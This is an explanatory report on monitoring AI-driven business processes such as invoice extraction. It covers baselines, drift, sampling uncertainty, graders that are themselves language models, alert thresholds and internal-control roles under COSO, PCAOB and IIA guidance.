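# Monitoring AI-driven business processes: baselines, alert thresholds and evidence of human response

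## AI-driven processes, their controls and the people who check them

An AI-driven process is a business process in which an AI system's output decides or strongly influences what happens to a case, such as a supplier's invoice, an insurance claim or a bank payment to be matched to an order. Clerks used to do this work, and software with fixed rules later took over parts of it. Companies now use machine-learning models for much of the reading, matching and scoring. These are often large language models, which learn from large amounts of text and produce text in response.

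Monitoring such a process means measuring how it behaves, comparing the result with a baseline and alerting someone when the two diverge. The baseline is the recorded level and normal variation of the same measure from a time when the process worked acceptably. An auditor who later judges the monitoring also asks whether anyone acted on the alert.

### The invoice example

For example, a company might use an AI system to read 20,000 supplier invoices a month. The system either posts each invoice (enters the amount in the company's books as due for payment) or sends it to a queue for human review. Each week, staff randomly select 400 of the invoices completed that week, including those a person reviewed, and re-check them against the original documents. An invoice counts as wrong if the books show the wrong supplier, amount, tax, date or account. Management accepts an error rate of 2%.

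At that rate the company accepts 400 wrong invoices a month. A weekly sample of 400 invoices, a little under a tenth of the week's total, contains eight wrong ones on average. Staff have to draw the sample at random from both paths. If they drew it only from the review queue, they would see only invoices that the system had already marked as doubtful and would miss errors in the rest.

### One invoice, from arrival to payment

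The easiest way to understand such a process is to follow a single invoice through it. Auditors call this a walkthrough. Under *AS 2201*, the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) standard for audits of internal control over financial reporting, they trace one transaction from its origin to the financial records, using the same documents and systems as the company's staff.

To process a scanned invoice automatically, a company can use optical character recognition (OCR) software to turn the image into text and a language model to pick out the supplier, amounts and dates. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (2026), a study of automations built on the workflow platform n8n, includes an invoice tracker of this kind that uses Claude for the extraction step. Claude receives only the OCR text, so if the OCR software has misread a smudged 8 as a 3, the amount will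 be wrong even if the extraction is perfect. A company that measures only the final output will have trouble finding where such an error began.

The next group of checks needs no AI. *MADP* (2026), which describes an invoice pipeline in live use, lists several: subtotal plus tax must equal the total within a tolerance, the line items must add up to the header amount, the invoice date must precede the due date, and the VAT rate must be a legal one. When a field passes, the pipeline raises its confidence score (the estimated likelihood that the output is right) to near certainty. These checks are exact and take little computation, but an invoice that adds up correctly passes all of them even if it belongs to a different supplier.

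Invoices with a confidence score above some threshold now go straight into the books, and the others go to a person. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (2026) proposes a design for financial documents in which the operator first chooses how much error to tolerate among the automatically approved fields. The software then searches a set of test documents for a threshold that keeps errors within that limit. The amount of human work depends on how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. In one test in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026), the answers above the threshold were 95% accurate and made up 62% of the workload. At those rates, 12,400 of 20,000 invoices would be posted without review, and about 620 of those would be wrong. Even if reviewers caught every error in the queue, the overall error rate would be 3.1%, so a company with a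 2% limit would have to raise the threshold and send more invoices to people. The test also relied on the assumption that production cases resemble the cases used to choose the threshold, which monitoring is meant to check.

A reviewer compares each queued invoice with the extracted fields and corrects any errors. In the *MADP* deployment, this takes about 45 seconds per flagged document, compared with about 120 seconds for processing the same invoices entirely by hand. However, the n8n study found that workflows mostly connect the model's output directly to an action, with no explicit human step in between. The study examined the workflows' design files, which cannot prove what the model decides on real inputs, so the finding concerns how people build workflows and is limited evidence about the harm that follows.

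Finally, the company pays the supplier, and the result becomes visible outside the AI system. The supplier may dispute the amount, an accountant may reverse the entry, or nothing may happen because the invoice was right. The company can measure the process at each of these points.

| Point in the process | What the company can measure there |
|---|---|
| Arrival | Number of invoices; share with an unfamiliar layout |
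| Text recognition and extraction | Share of fields left empty; spread of confidence scores |
| Arithmetic and rule checks | Share of invoices that fail each check |
| Split between posting and queue | Share posted without review |
| Human review | Share of outputs that reviewers override; age of the items in the queue |
| Business result | Errors in the weekly sample; entries reversed later; supplier disputes |

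The early measures are quick to collect but indirect. *Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis* (2026), a report on a prototype for insurance claims, recommends tracking how often the system falls back on a universal template for documents it does not recognize, because extraction is poorer with that template. It recommends building a specialized template once a new format exceeds 5% of the volume, and also tracking how often each field has a value. A sudden change in either rate suggests a problem but does not show that any particular claim is wrong. The weekly sample in the invoice example does show whether a particular invoice is wrong, because a person checks the document, but the results arrive days later and cover only a fraction of the cases.

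### How AI outputs differ from rule-based automation

Companies automated invoice work long before language models, using software robots that copied figures between systems according to fixed rules. Emett, Eulerich and colleagues (2026) contrast these robots with generative AI throughout *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)*, their guidance for COSO, a joint body of five US-based accounting and audit associations. A rule-based robot is deterministic, so the same input gives the same output, and anyone who can read the rule can predict it. A generative model's output is probabilistic, meaning that it is the likely answer given the input, and it can be wrong while appearing quite certain. Emett and colleagues therefore advise treating each output as a claim that needs validation.

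Small differences in the input can change how an AI model interprets it more than a person would expect. Alexiou (2024), in *AI Risk and Mitigation*, gave a chatbot a story about an auditor whose company asks him to work longer hours for less pay after awarding its executives a large bonus. When the auditor replied that it would be an honor, the chatbot recognized the sarcasm. When he replied only "Sure, I can work", it took him to be happy. Models have improved a great deal since then, and a current one may well pass this test. Similar errors with invoices are harder to anticipate. In an example from the COSO guidance, a supplier's new contract template has unusually worded discount terms, and the extraction tool reads them as "no discount".

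Errors of that sort repeat because a model that misreads a layout will tend to misread it on every invoice that uses it, whereas a tired clerk's mistakes are scattered. Suppose one supplier sends 300 of the 20,000 invoices each month and changes its form so that the system reads the order number as the amount. If the arithmetic checks miss the error and the confidence scores stay high, the company posts 300 wrong invoices, and this one fault uses up three quarters of the 2% limit. Repetition also makes the fault easier to spot. A random sample of 400 invoices would contain on average six from that supplier, all wrong in the same way, which is much easier to recognize than six unrelated errors.

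The system's behavior can also change without any action by the company. A vendor may update the model or the OCR software behind it, and Emett and colleagues warn that such changes sometimes come "without visible notice". In one of their illustrative cases, a legal team uses AI to find termination clauses in supplier contracts, and the vendor's OCR update makes the results worse. The team returns to the old version within 24 hours of finding out, but the check that found the problem ran only quarterly, so a fault could go unseen for almost three months. The company's own staff can have the same effect by rewording a prompt, the standing instruction that tells the model what to do. Under the guidance, prompts should therefore have approval and version history, like any other controlled setting.

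Drift is a shift in inputs, outputs or accuracy after the baseline was set, and it can happen without any change to the software. Alexiou gives the example of a fraud detector that displays only cases with at least a 90% probability of fraud. Its developers may have chosen that threshold based on the amount of fraud at the time of training, and it can become unsuitable when the amount of fraud changes.

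This undermines benchmarking, a shortcut that PCAOB allows and auditors have long used for automated controls. The auditor tests a control once and in later years need only verify that it has not changed, provided the company's general controls over program changes, access and computer operations remain effective. Benchmarking suits stable software whose source code nobody at the company can alter. The rules do not mention AI, but a hosted model that its vendor may revise at any time fits their conditions poorly. AI differs from ordinary software in degree, however, as PCAOB notes that a program written on the assumption that all amounts are positive will also fail once credits appear in the file.

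### Controls, and two kinds of deviation

The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) defines a control as any action by management, the board or others to manage risk and make the organization more likely to meet its objectives. The PCAOB distinguishes preventive controls, which aim to stop an error or fraud from occurring, from detective controls, which aim to find one that has already occurred. In the invoice company, the arithmetic checks and the confidence threshold are preventive because they act before an invoice reaches the books, while the weekly sample is detective.

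GAO's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), the US government's rules for its own agencies, emphasize preventive controls. These make sense for payments because it is easier not to send money than to get it back. With an AI system, the main preventive control may depend on a confidence score that the same system produces, so the output and the score can be wrong together. The company then needs a detective control that does not rely on the score, which is the purpose of the weekly sample.

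A control can fail in its design or in its operation. Design effectiveness means that the control would meet its purpose if competent people with the necessary authority carried it out as described. Operating effectiveness means that such people did carry it out as described over the period. If the company drew its 400 invoices from the review queue alone, the control would have a design fault that careful work could not fix. If the procedure were sound but staff skipped it during a busy month-end, the fault would be in operation. The same would be true if the person who re-checked the sample could not identify a wrong tax code, because the PCAOB counts missing competence or authority as a deficiency in operation even when every step took place.

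Engineers and auditors use the word "deviation" for different things. A process deviation is a departure of the process from its baseline or its rules, such as a rise in the error rate from 1% to 4%. A control deviation is an instance in which a control did not operate as designed, such as an alert nobody reviewed. A process can deviate while its control works, as when the error rate jumps and the responsible manager investigates as the procedure requires. A control can also fail while the process is fine, as when the error rate stays at 1% all quarter but nobody draws the sample. People resist calling the second case a failure because no harm resulted. Under PCAOB standards, however, an auditor cannot infer that a control is effective from the absence of errors and must test the control directly. The standards do accept that a control may count as effective even if it did not operate perfectly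 every time.

### Who does what

Each control needs a control owner, the named person answerable for whether it works. Alexiou quotes an office saying about what happens without one: "If it's not somebody's problem, it's nobody's problem." In the invoice company, the owner would probably be the head of accounts payable. Emett and colleagues want owners to have the authority to make changes as well as responsibility for the outcome. An owner who can see the error rate climbing but cannot stop automatic posting lacks that authority.

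The reviewer works through the queue and accepts or overrides the AI output. The COSO guidance recommends separating this job from the ability to change the system's settings. Otherwise, a reviewer with a long queue could shorten it by lowering the threshold.

The risk function monitors and challenges the people who run the process. It might ask why the accepted error rate is 2%, or test whether the weekly sample is random. But it is still part of management, and the IIA considers it never fully independent of management, whoever it reports to.

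Internal auditors are independent of management and answer to the board. They give assurance, an objective assessment the board can rely on, and may also give advice. They may not make management's decisions, so an internal auditor who chose the alert thresholds could not then give independent assurance on them. In the IIA's Three Lines Model, operational management is the first line, the risk function is the second and internal audit is the third. According to the IIA's *Statements of Position*, a new version of the model replaced the earlier position paper on July 8, 2026. Mims (2026) reports in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* that the core structure is unchanged.

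In an audit under the US standard, the external auditor is concerned more narrowly with whether the controls would prevent or detect a material misstatement in the financial statements. She may have little interest in an AI system that pays small suppliers late, but she will be concerned about one that books large invoices to the wrong year. The PCAOB also specifies that the auditor's own procedures are not part of the company's internal control, so the company cannot count the annual audit as one of its checks on the AI system.

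### From measure to audit test

These people and controls are linked in a sequence from measure to baseline, threshold, alert, investigation, record and audit test. The invoice company measures the errors in its weekly sample. Its baseline, taken from a period when the process worked acceptably, shows how many errors a sample usually contains and how much the count varies from week to week. The company uses the baseline and the 2% limit to set a threshold. One week the count crosses the threshold, and the head of accounts payable receives an alert. She investigates, finds that most of the wrong invoices come from one supplier with a new layout, and has that supplier's invoices sent to the queue until the extraction works again. She records what she found, what she did and why she closed the alert. Months later an auditor selects that alert from the list and tests whether she responded as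 she recorded, because the alert alone is evidence only that the system sent a message.

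## Choosing measures and setting the baseline

The head of accounts payable can respond to rising errors only if the company tracks a measure that changes when errors rise and knows how much that measure normally varies. Direct measures of errors are slower than indirect ones, so the company needs to know what each kind can detect and miss.

### Four kinds of measure

A company can measure what goes into the AI system, what comes out of it, how the cases turn out, and what the human reviewers do.

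| Kind of measure | Examples for invoices | What a change can reveal | What it can miss | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Share of scanned documents; mix of suppliers and languages; missing order numbers | New layouts, broken data feeds, corrupted files | A change in what the right answer is | Minutes to a day |
| Outputs | Spread of confidence scores; share sent to review; share booked to each account | A changed model, prompt or OCR version; unfamiliar documents | Errors with high confidence scores | Minutes to a day |
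| Outcomes | Errors in the checked sample; reversed entries; supplier disputes | Wrong results, whatever the cause | Errors outside the sample that nobody reports | Days to months |
| Reviewer behavior | Override rate; time per case | Errors that reviewers notice in the queue | Everything posted without review | Hours to days |

Input measures are available quickly because nobody has to check first whether an invoice is right. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026), a framework for responding to changes in live models, calculates measures based only on inputs immediately, and calculates those that need the correct answer once it arrives. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a literature review, lists wrong formats and missing values among the causes of prediction errors. Software can count both as documents come in.

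However, a change in the inputs is a poor guide to whether the results have worsened. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that input measures correlate only weakly with loss of performance. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) cites a 2022 study by Eck and colleagues of supply-chain models in live use. In that study, every statistical test for changed inputs gave a highly significant result, but none of the changes mattered in operation. With thousands of cases, a test will pick up very small shifts, such as a supplier's new logo.

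The opposite problem, errors that don't change the input or output measures, is more serious. Suppose the company reorganizes its departments in April and half of its cost accounts get new numbers. The invoices look the same as in March, and the model assigns the same accounts with the same confidence, but many of those assignments are now wrong. *Label-Free Detection* makes the general point that without correct answers to compare against, the only drift one can detect is a change in the inputs.

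Output measures are most useful for catching changes in the software. Emett and colleagues recommend watching for shifts in the distribution of confidence scores, which may be an early sign of a problem. If the share of invoices posted without review falls from 62% to 50% overnight while the mix of documents stays the same, the company should check whether someone changed the model, the prompt or the OCR software.

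Only outcome measures directly show whether the results are right. US bank supervisors call comparing a model's outputs with actual outcomes "outcomes analysis" in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which is non-binding and does not cover generative AI. Some outcome measures are biased. Supplier complaints can miss overpayments, because a supplier who is paid too much has less reason to complain than one who is paid too little. The number of reversed entries depends on how carefully accountants look for mistakes as well as on how many there are. Checking a random sample of invoices avoids both problems but takes more staff time. At the 120 seconds per invoice that manual processing takes in the MADP deployment, checking 400 invoices a week would take a little over 13 hours.

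An error rate also gives little information about what caused the errors. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* points out that corrupted data and a real change in which answers are right can look alike in an error rate. If the share of missing fields jumped in the same week as the errors, a broken data feed is the more likely explanation. A company therefore needs several kinds of measure, even if it trusts the checked sample most.

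Reviewer behavior is easy to record, but it covers only the cases in the review queue and can be interpreted in several ways. For example, a falling override rate could mean that the system has improved or that the reviewers have stopped looking closely.

Each measure also needs an exact definition, because small differences in definition can change the result considerably. If a system reads ten fields per invoice and gets each one right 99.5% of the time, with independent errors, about 5% of invoices will contain at least one wrong field. For the same work, a vendor could report an error rate of 0.5% by counting fields and the company 5% by counting invoices. The company should also decide whether to measure errors by number of invoices or by dollar value, since one wrong invoice for $500,000 can matter more than a hundred for $50 each.

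### Evidence from deployed systems

The best evidence on which measures reveal a decline comes from hospitals, where researchers can compare predictions with what happened to patients. The US Veterans Health Administration uses the Care Assessment Needs algorithm to estimate each patient's risk of hospitalization or death within 90 days. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) recalculated the scores for 2016 to 2020 using the original formula and compared them with outcomes across 27.8 million observations. The share of high-risk flags that proved correct fell from 18.3% to 14.3%. The researchers estimate that the drift produced 18,288 additional false positives.

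Overall accuracy, calculated by adding the correct flags and correct non-flags in the paper's yearly figures, was 89.87% in both the first year and the last. Hospitalization and death fell from 3.8% of patients to 3.0%, so the algorithm was right about more of the patients it did not flag and fewer of those it did, and the two changes canceled out. Counting the flags would not have revealed the change either. The score is a percentile rank and a flag marks roughly the top tenth, so about 10% of patients are flagged every year.

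The same thing could happen with a system that looks for duplicate invoices. If 1% of invoices are duplicates, a system that flags nothing is 99% accurate. The company should instead measure the share of flags that are correct and the share of real duplicates the system finds. Kolla and colleagues likewise advise choosing measures according to how people use the output. Their study covers one health system, and its results for the early years are reconstructed because the algorithm only went live in January 2019. They found no significant drift from 2016 to 2018, and the pronounced changes came with the COVID-19 pandemic.

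*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four AI systems in a large healthcare organization for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody changed the models, their input definitions or their decision thresholds. One system predicted which inpatients would deteriorate. Its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random patient who deteriorates above one who does not, was 0.82 in validation, 0.81 in the first six months of use and 0.78 afterwards. Its calibration slope, which is ideally 1, fell much faster over the same periods, from 1.01 to 0.88 and then 0.71. A slope below 1 means that high estimates of risk tend to be too high and low ones too low. A team that monitored only AUROC would have seen almost no change in the first six months.

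Missing inputs and data delays were the quick measures that best tracked this decline. In the same system, their standardized associations with the calibration slope were −0.42 and −0.35, respectively, compared with −0.05 for changes in patient demographics. Missing inputs had a clear negative association in all four systems. Override behavior, which was recorded in two of the systems, had associations of only −0.07 and −0.06, with intervals that included zero. These are correlations from a single organization, so they do not prove that missing data caused the decline. Still, they are a good reason for an invoice company to count empty fields and late files before buying anything more elaborate.

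Some AI systems keep performing well after deployment. *Implementation and prospective performance evaluation of an intraoperative duration prediction model* reports no measurable decline over ten months in the performance of a tool that predicts how long surgery will take. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* notes that most studies of declining performance used research datasets rather than data from live systems. That makes it hard to say how often deployed systems get worse, so a company has to measure its own.

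### When the truth arrives late

The delay before the correct answer is known varies widely. According to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), it is several days for most credit card fraud and months to years for insurance claims, so an insurer that waited for final outcomes would be assessing how its model performed months or years earlier. In Kopanitsa's study, the delay ranged from 24 hours for patient deterioration to eight weeks for some confirmed diagnoses.

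The first remedy is to group outcomes by the date of the decision and compare the groups at the same age. Suppose suppliers eventually dispute 60 of January's invoices, 24 of them within 30 days. By the end of March, they have disputed 25 of February's invoices within 30 days. The correct comparison is between 25 and 24, which shows no real change, whereas comparing 25 with 60 would suggest a large improvement.

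The second is to have a person produce an answer sooner. An invoice contains its own amount and date, so someone can check them the same day. When a claim may end in court, its final cost is not known yet, but an experienced claims handler can score it without seeing the model's score, and the company can track how often the two disagree. The handler may also be wrong, so the company should check this measure against the real outcomes once they arrive.

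The third is to estimate accuracy from the system's own confidence scores. If 1,000 invoices have an average score of 0.97, one would expect about 30 to be wrong. NannyML, an open-source monitoring tool, uses a more developed form of this idea. *Evidence Sufficiency* warns that the method works only while the scores remain calibrated, and drift undermines calibration. Kopanitsa's results add to this concern because calibration was the first thing to deteriorate. The estimated error rate could stay low while the real one climbed.

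Other methods are designed to separate harmful changes from harmless ones. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) proposes one based on disagreement between predictive models and reports few false alarms when the inputs shift without harming performance. The tests used standard benchmarks and a large hospital dataset, so the method's value for invoices or claims is still uncertain.

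When a fast measure changes, the company can immediately have people check more of the affected cases. Every few months, it should also check whether the measure rose before the errors did. If it never did, the company can stop using the measure.

### The uncertainty in a checked sample

In the invoice example, an average week's sample contains 8 wrong invoices out of 400, or 2%. The true rate for that week could be higher or lower because a different random draw would have contained different invoices. A 95% confidence interval gives a range for the true rate, calculated by a method that captures it in about 95 of 100 such samples. For small error rates, the Wilson interval is a good choice. With error share p, sample size n and z = 1.96, its limits are:

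(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.02 and n = 400, this gives a range of about 1.0% to 3.9%. At 20,000 invoices a month, that is about 200 to 780 wrong invoices. One week with a 2% error rate is therefore weak evidence that the process is within its 2% limit.

Larger samples narrow the interval, but slowly. The table shows the interval for an observed error rate of 2% at several sample sizes.

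| Invoices checked | Errors found | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1,600 (four weeks) | 32 | 1.4% to 2.8% |
| 400 (one week) | 8 | 1.0% to 3.9% |
| 100 | 2 | 0.6% to 7.0% |
| 50 | 1 | 0.4% to 10.5% |

Splitting the sample by supplier or language makes each estimate less precise. If the company handles invoices in eight languages in equal numbers, each language gets 50 of the 400 sampled invoices, and an observed error rate of 2% is compatible with a true rate of over 10%. Estimates for single suppliers are too imprecise to be useful. If the weekly sample contains six invoices from the supplier that sends 300 a month and all six are right, the upper limit for its error rate is still 39%, so a moderate rise would go unnoticed.

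If one segment is especially important, staff can check a larger proportion of it and then weight the results by each segment's share of the total. Suppose foreign-language invoices are 10% of all invoices. Staff check 200 of them and find 10 errors (5%), then check 200 of the others and find 3 (1.5%). The overall rate is 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 1.5% = 1.85%. Dividing 13 errors by 400 would give 3.25%, which is too high because foreign-language invoices make up half of the sample.

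### AI models as graders

Because human checking is slow and expensive, many companies have a second AI model grade the first one's output. Researchers call this "LLM-as-a-judge". A grader could check all 20,000 invoices rather than a sample, which would remove most of the sampling uncertainty, but its mistakes would distort the result.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) works out the size of this distortion. Suppose a grader passes 95% of the correct invoices and catches 90% of the wrong ones. In 1,000 invoices with a true error rate of 2%, it wrongly rejects 49 of the 980 correct invoices and catches 18 of the 20 wrong ones. It therefore reports 67 errors, a rate of 6.7%, and most of those are the grader's own mistakes. If the true error rate doubles to 4%, the reported rate rises by only about a quarter, to 8.4%.

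One can correct for this if the grader's two success rates are known:

True accuracy = (share the grader passes + share of wrong cases it catches − 1) ÷ (share of correct cases it passes + share of wrong cases it catches − 1)

In the example, this gives (0.933 + 0.90 − 1) ÷ (0.95 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.98, the true accuracy. People still have to check some cases, because the two rates must come from cases that both people and the grader have judged. With a 2% error rate, 400 randomly chosen invoices contain only about eight wrong ones, too few to measure how many the grader catches. The company would have to collect wrong invoices over several months. Under Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing the human effort, a set of 400 would contain about 37 wrong invoices at these rates.

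The grader saves human work only if it is accurate enough. Lee and colleagues compare using a fixed number of human checks to estimate the error rate directly with using them to correct a grader that judges an unlimited number of cases. Suppose the true error rate is 2%, the number of checks is large, and the grader is equally accurate on right and wrong invoices. By their formula, the grader must then judge more than 98% of each correctly to give a more precise estimate than the human checks alone. They tested seven graders on Chatbot Arena, a benchmark in which people choose the better of two chatbot answers, and none reached the required level. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini did. A current model may well do better on invoices, because whether an amount is right is a clearer question than which answer people prefer, but the company would have to test it.

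A grader's errors also follow patterns. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) lists several documented in earlier research, including a preference for longer answers, answers in a certain position and the grader's own output. The last is a reason not to use the same model for extraction and grading, since it might misread the same smudged digit twice. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) adds that graders can judge some kinds of case better than others, and that most existing systems either treat graders' verdicts as the truth or apply rough corrections.

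*Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026) tested graders on deciding whether two database records describe the same thing, a task similar to matching an invoice to a supplier. When the prompt revealed the recorded answer, the correlation between the graders' scores and people's was only 0.23 to 0.41 for true matches, compared with 0.78 to 0.87 for non-matches. The graders may have relied on the answer they were shown. But according to the paper, people gave all the true matches high scores, which by itself lowers the correlation, and each group had only about 50 pairs. Even so, it is safer to have the grader read the amount from the document without seeing the first model's answer and let ordinary software compare the two.

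*Metric Match* (2026) describes another type of correction, which uses a small random set of human labels to adjust the automatic result. The common version adds the average difference between the human and AI verdicts in that set. Lee and colleagues show that this correction becomes biased if the error rate has changed since people labeled the set, which is the kind of change monitoring is supposed to detect. Their own formula avoids this problem as long as the grader behaves as before. A new invoice layout could change the grader's behavior too, so people should keep checking fresh random samples.

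Human checkers also make mistakes, and *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) points to their biases and the difficulty of judging long, complex outputs. It makes sense for an invoice company to use the grader to search all invoices for suspicious ones and the human-checked sample to estimate the error rate. The company should also record the grader's version, because scores may shift if the underlying model changes, as *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) warned.

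### Where the baseline comes from

Once the company has chosen its measures, it needs to know their normal values. It can get these from four common sources, each with a different weakness.

The earlier human process shows what the business used to accept and how volumes vary over the year. But many companies never counted their clerks' errors, or counted them differently, and clerks produced no confidence scores.

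In a parallel run, the AI system and the clerks process the same invoices for several weeks, and only the clerks' results go into the books. This gives the fairest comparison because both process identical documents. It is also expensive, and whenever their results differ, someone has to find out which was right.

A validation set is a collection of past documents with known answers. It gives a result in a day, but the documents may be cleaner or older than those now arriving. All four of Kopanitsa's systems passed validation with calibration slopes close to 1.0, but in the first six months of use, the slopes were already between 0.86 and 0.95.

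The first stable weeks of live operation reflect real conditions and provide all four kinds of measure. However, the company could record a fault as normal, because an error rate can hold steady at 5%. Before accepting these weeks as a baseline, the company should check enough invoices to tell whether the error rate is below its 2% limit. Finding 20 errors in 1,600 invoices gives an interval of 0.8% to 1.9%, which supports the claim that the rate is below the limit. Finding 32 errors, a rate of exactly 2%, would not support it.

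Most companies will need a combination of baseline sources. The invoice company could use the validation set to decide whether the system is ready for a trial, the parallel run to set the baseline error rate, and the first live weeks to set baselines for the inputs, the outputs and the reviewers.

### Cleaning and dividing the baseline data

The next step is to remove periods with known faults, such as a week when a scanner cut off the right edge of every page. Staff should remove a week only if they can name the cause, show that it distorted the measure and explain why it is not part of normal operation. If they also remove weeks that merely look bad, the remaining data will vary too little and ordinary weeks will later set off false alarms. The backlog at every month-end close also has a known cause, but it belongs in the baseline because it will happen again.

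For the same reason, the baseline should cover a full business cycle. A four-week baseline includes one month-end but may miss the quarter-end, and only a full year includes the annual close and the summer holidays. Most companies cannot wait a year to start monitoring, so they can approve a provisional baseline after the first quarter-end, take the seasonal pattern in volumes from the earlier human process, and revise the baseline after twelve months.

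The company should then split the baseline by segment wherever the system's performance differs. The contract-clause tool in Emett and colleagues' case, for example, was accurate on clean PDFs and much worse on scanned faxes. Suppose the invoice system has an error rate of 1% on PDFs and 11% on scans, and 10% of invoices are scans. If the share of scans doubles, the overall error rate rises from 2% to 3%, although the system performs as before on both types. With only an overall baseline, staff would look for a fault in the model, when the solution is to send scans to the review queue or ask suppliers for PDFs.

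Small segments give imprecise estimates, so the company should divide the checked sample into only a few segments and combine several months of data for the smaller ones. Input and output measures do not have this problem because software can count every invoice. The company can therefore track missing fields for each supplier, even if it can estimate error rates only for large groups.

### The missed accrual

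An overall baseline can hide an error that affects only one supplier, as another of the COSO guidance's illustrative cases shows. A corporate accounting team used generative AI to predict accruals from past invoice patterns and record them automatically. An accrual is an expense that a company books after receiving goods or services but before the invoice arrives. One supplier then began sending its invoices every quarter instead of every month. The model missed this, so it left that supplier's monthly accrual out of the books.

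The team found the omission when it compared the month's figures with what it expected. Closing the books took longer, and the error contributed to an adjustment the following month. The team then added alerts for changed billing patterns, variance thresholds that trigger a human investigation, and a review of the accrual logic by the controller (the head of accounting) at each close.

Most of the measures described so far would have missed this. One absent invoice does not noticeably change a monthly total of 20,000. A sample of recorded entries cannot include an entry that nobody recorded. There may have been no confidence score, and a supplier who bills quarterly has no reason to complain. To find a missing item, the company needs a list of what should have arrived or been booked. For regular suppliers, that means a baseline of how often each one bills and for how much, and a monthly report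 of those that departed from it.

### Versions and approval

A baseline describes a particular setup, so its record should identify that setup. Emett and colleagues expect management to document the prompt, configuration and model version when it relies on AI output as evidence for a control over financial reporting. For the invoice company, the record would also include the OCR version, the confidence threshold, the definition of an error, the dates covered, the weeks removed and why, the size of each sample, and the version of any AI grader.

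The risk function should then have a chance to challenge the baseline before the control owner approves it. Approval matters because the people who run the process benefit from a wide range of normal values, which means fewer alerts and less work. The record lets someone else check whether the data justified that range.

### Keeping the judged weeks out of the baseline

Statisticians divide this kind of monitoring into two phases. In Phase I, they study past data, remove known faults and set the limits. In Phase II, they keep those limits fixed and compare new data with them. If they used the same weeks for both, a bad week would raise the average and widen the normal range, making that week less likely to be flagged.

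Suppose the checked samples in ten normal weeks contained 5, 11, 8, 6, 12, 8, 9, 4, 10 and 7 errors. The average is 8 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is about 2.6. The next three weeks have 18, 20 and 22 errors. Compared with the first ten weeks, even the 18 is almost four standard deviations above average, which is very unlikely to be chance. If the company calculates the baseline from all thirteen weeks, the average rises to 10.8 and the standard deviation to 5.8. All three bad weeks are then within two standard deviations and look fairly ordinary.

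Separating the phases also ensures that people set the limit before they see this week's result. Otherwise, they may be tempted to put the limit just above that result.

### Fixed or rolling

A fixed baseline stays the same until someone approves a new one. A rolling baseline uses the most recent period, such as the last twelve weeks, so it adapts automatically to growth and changes in the mix of suppliers. Its weakness is that it also adapts to slow deterioration.

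Suppose the error rate starts at 2% and rises by 0.1 percentage points every week. After 30 weeks it is 5%. The average of the previous twelve weeks is 4.35%, so the current week is 0.65 points above the rolling baseline, or fewer than three invoices in a sample of 400. That difference stays the same every week and is well within normal variation, so a weekly comparison with the rolling baseline will probably never cause concern. The difference from a fixed baseline of 2% is 3 points, or twelve invoices.

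A fixed baseline has the opposite weakness. If the company acquires a business in Spain, the mix of languages changes permanently. The old baseline will then produce false alarms until someone replaces it, and people who see such alarms every week soon stop reading them.

The choice between a fixed and a rolling baseline should depend on the measure. Error rates, reversals and the share of correct flags should have a fixed baseline, because the company wants to detect gradual changes in them. A rolling baseline, or a comparison with the same month last year, suits volumes and the mix of suppliers, which change for legitimate reasons. The company should still compare the rolling baseline with the original one every quarter to see how far it has moved. Emett and colleagues note that ongoing monitoring alone may have difficulty detecting gradual loss of accuracy, and they recommend separate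 periodic evaluations with historical data.

### When to set a new baseline

The company needs a new baseline when it deliberately changes something that affects the measures. Such changes include a new model or OCR version, a rewritten prompt, a different confidence threshold, a new definition of an error and a lasting change in the business, such as the Spanish acquisition. An unexplained rise in errors is never a reason to reset the baseline, because the fault would then count as normal.

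Before switching to a new model version, staff should run the old and new versions on the same documents. In Emett and colleagues' example of an expense-monitoring model, a retrained version goes live only after people have tested it alongside the previous one and both the control owner and the reviewers have signed off. Using the same documents removes week-to-week differences in the invoices, so even a moderate number of documents can show a change that weekly samples would not. If the new version sends 30% of invoices to review instead of 38% and makes no more errors than the old one, the company can approve a new baseline for the review share and keep the one for errors. The 2% limit stays the same because it reflects what management will accept.

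Until the new version has run for a full cycle, its baseline is provisional, and the company should check more invoices than usual. It should also keep the old baseline, because three successive updates could each add half a percentage point to the error rate and look acceptable compared with the previous version. Only a comparison with the original figures would show the total rise of one and a half points.

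The company can run the same set of old invoices, perhaps 200, through the system every week to catch changes that the vendor of a hosted model does not announce. Because the invoices stay the same, something in the software has changed if the results differ from earlier weeks by more than usual. Staff can then compare the new results with the known answers and decide whether the existing baseline still applies.

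## Setting alert thresholds for the process as a whole

With its baseline approved, the invoice company knows that a weekly sample of 400 usually contains about eight wrong invoices. It still has to decide how many should trigger an alert. Management accepts an error rate of 2%, or eight invoices in 400, but an alert for anything above eight would go off too often. Even if the true rate stays at exactly 2%, a random sample contains nine or more errors in 41% of weeks, so the head of accounts payable would get about 21 alerts a year about a process that had not changed.

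### Statistical limits and tolerances

A statistical limit, calculated from the baseline, is the point beyond which chance no longer explains a reading well, so a reading past it suggests that the process has changed. A tolerance is the worst result the company will accept, based on harm, money or law. The two are easy to confuse in the invoice example because both start from 2%.

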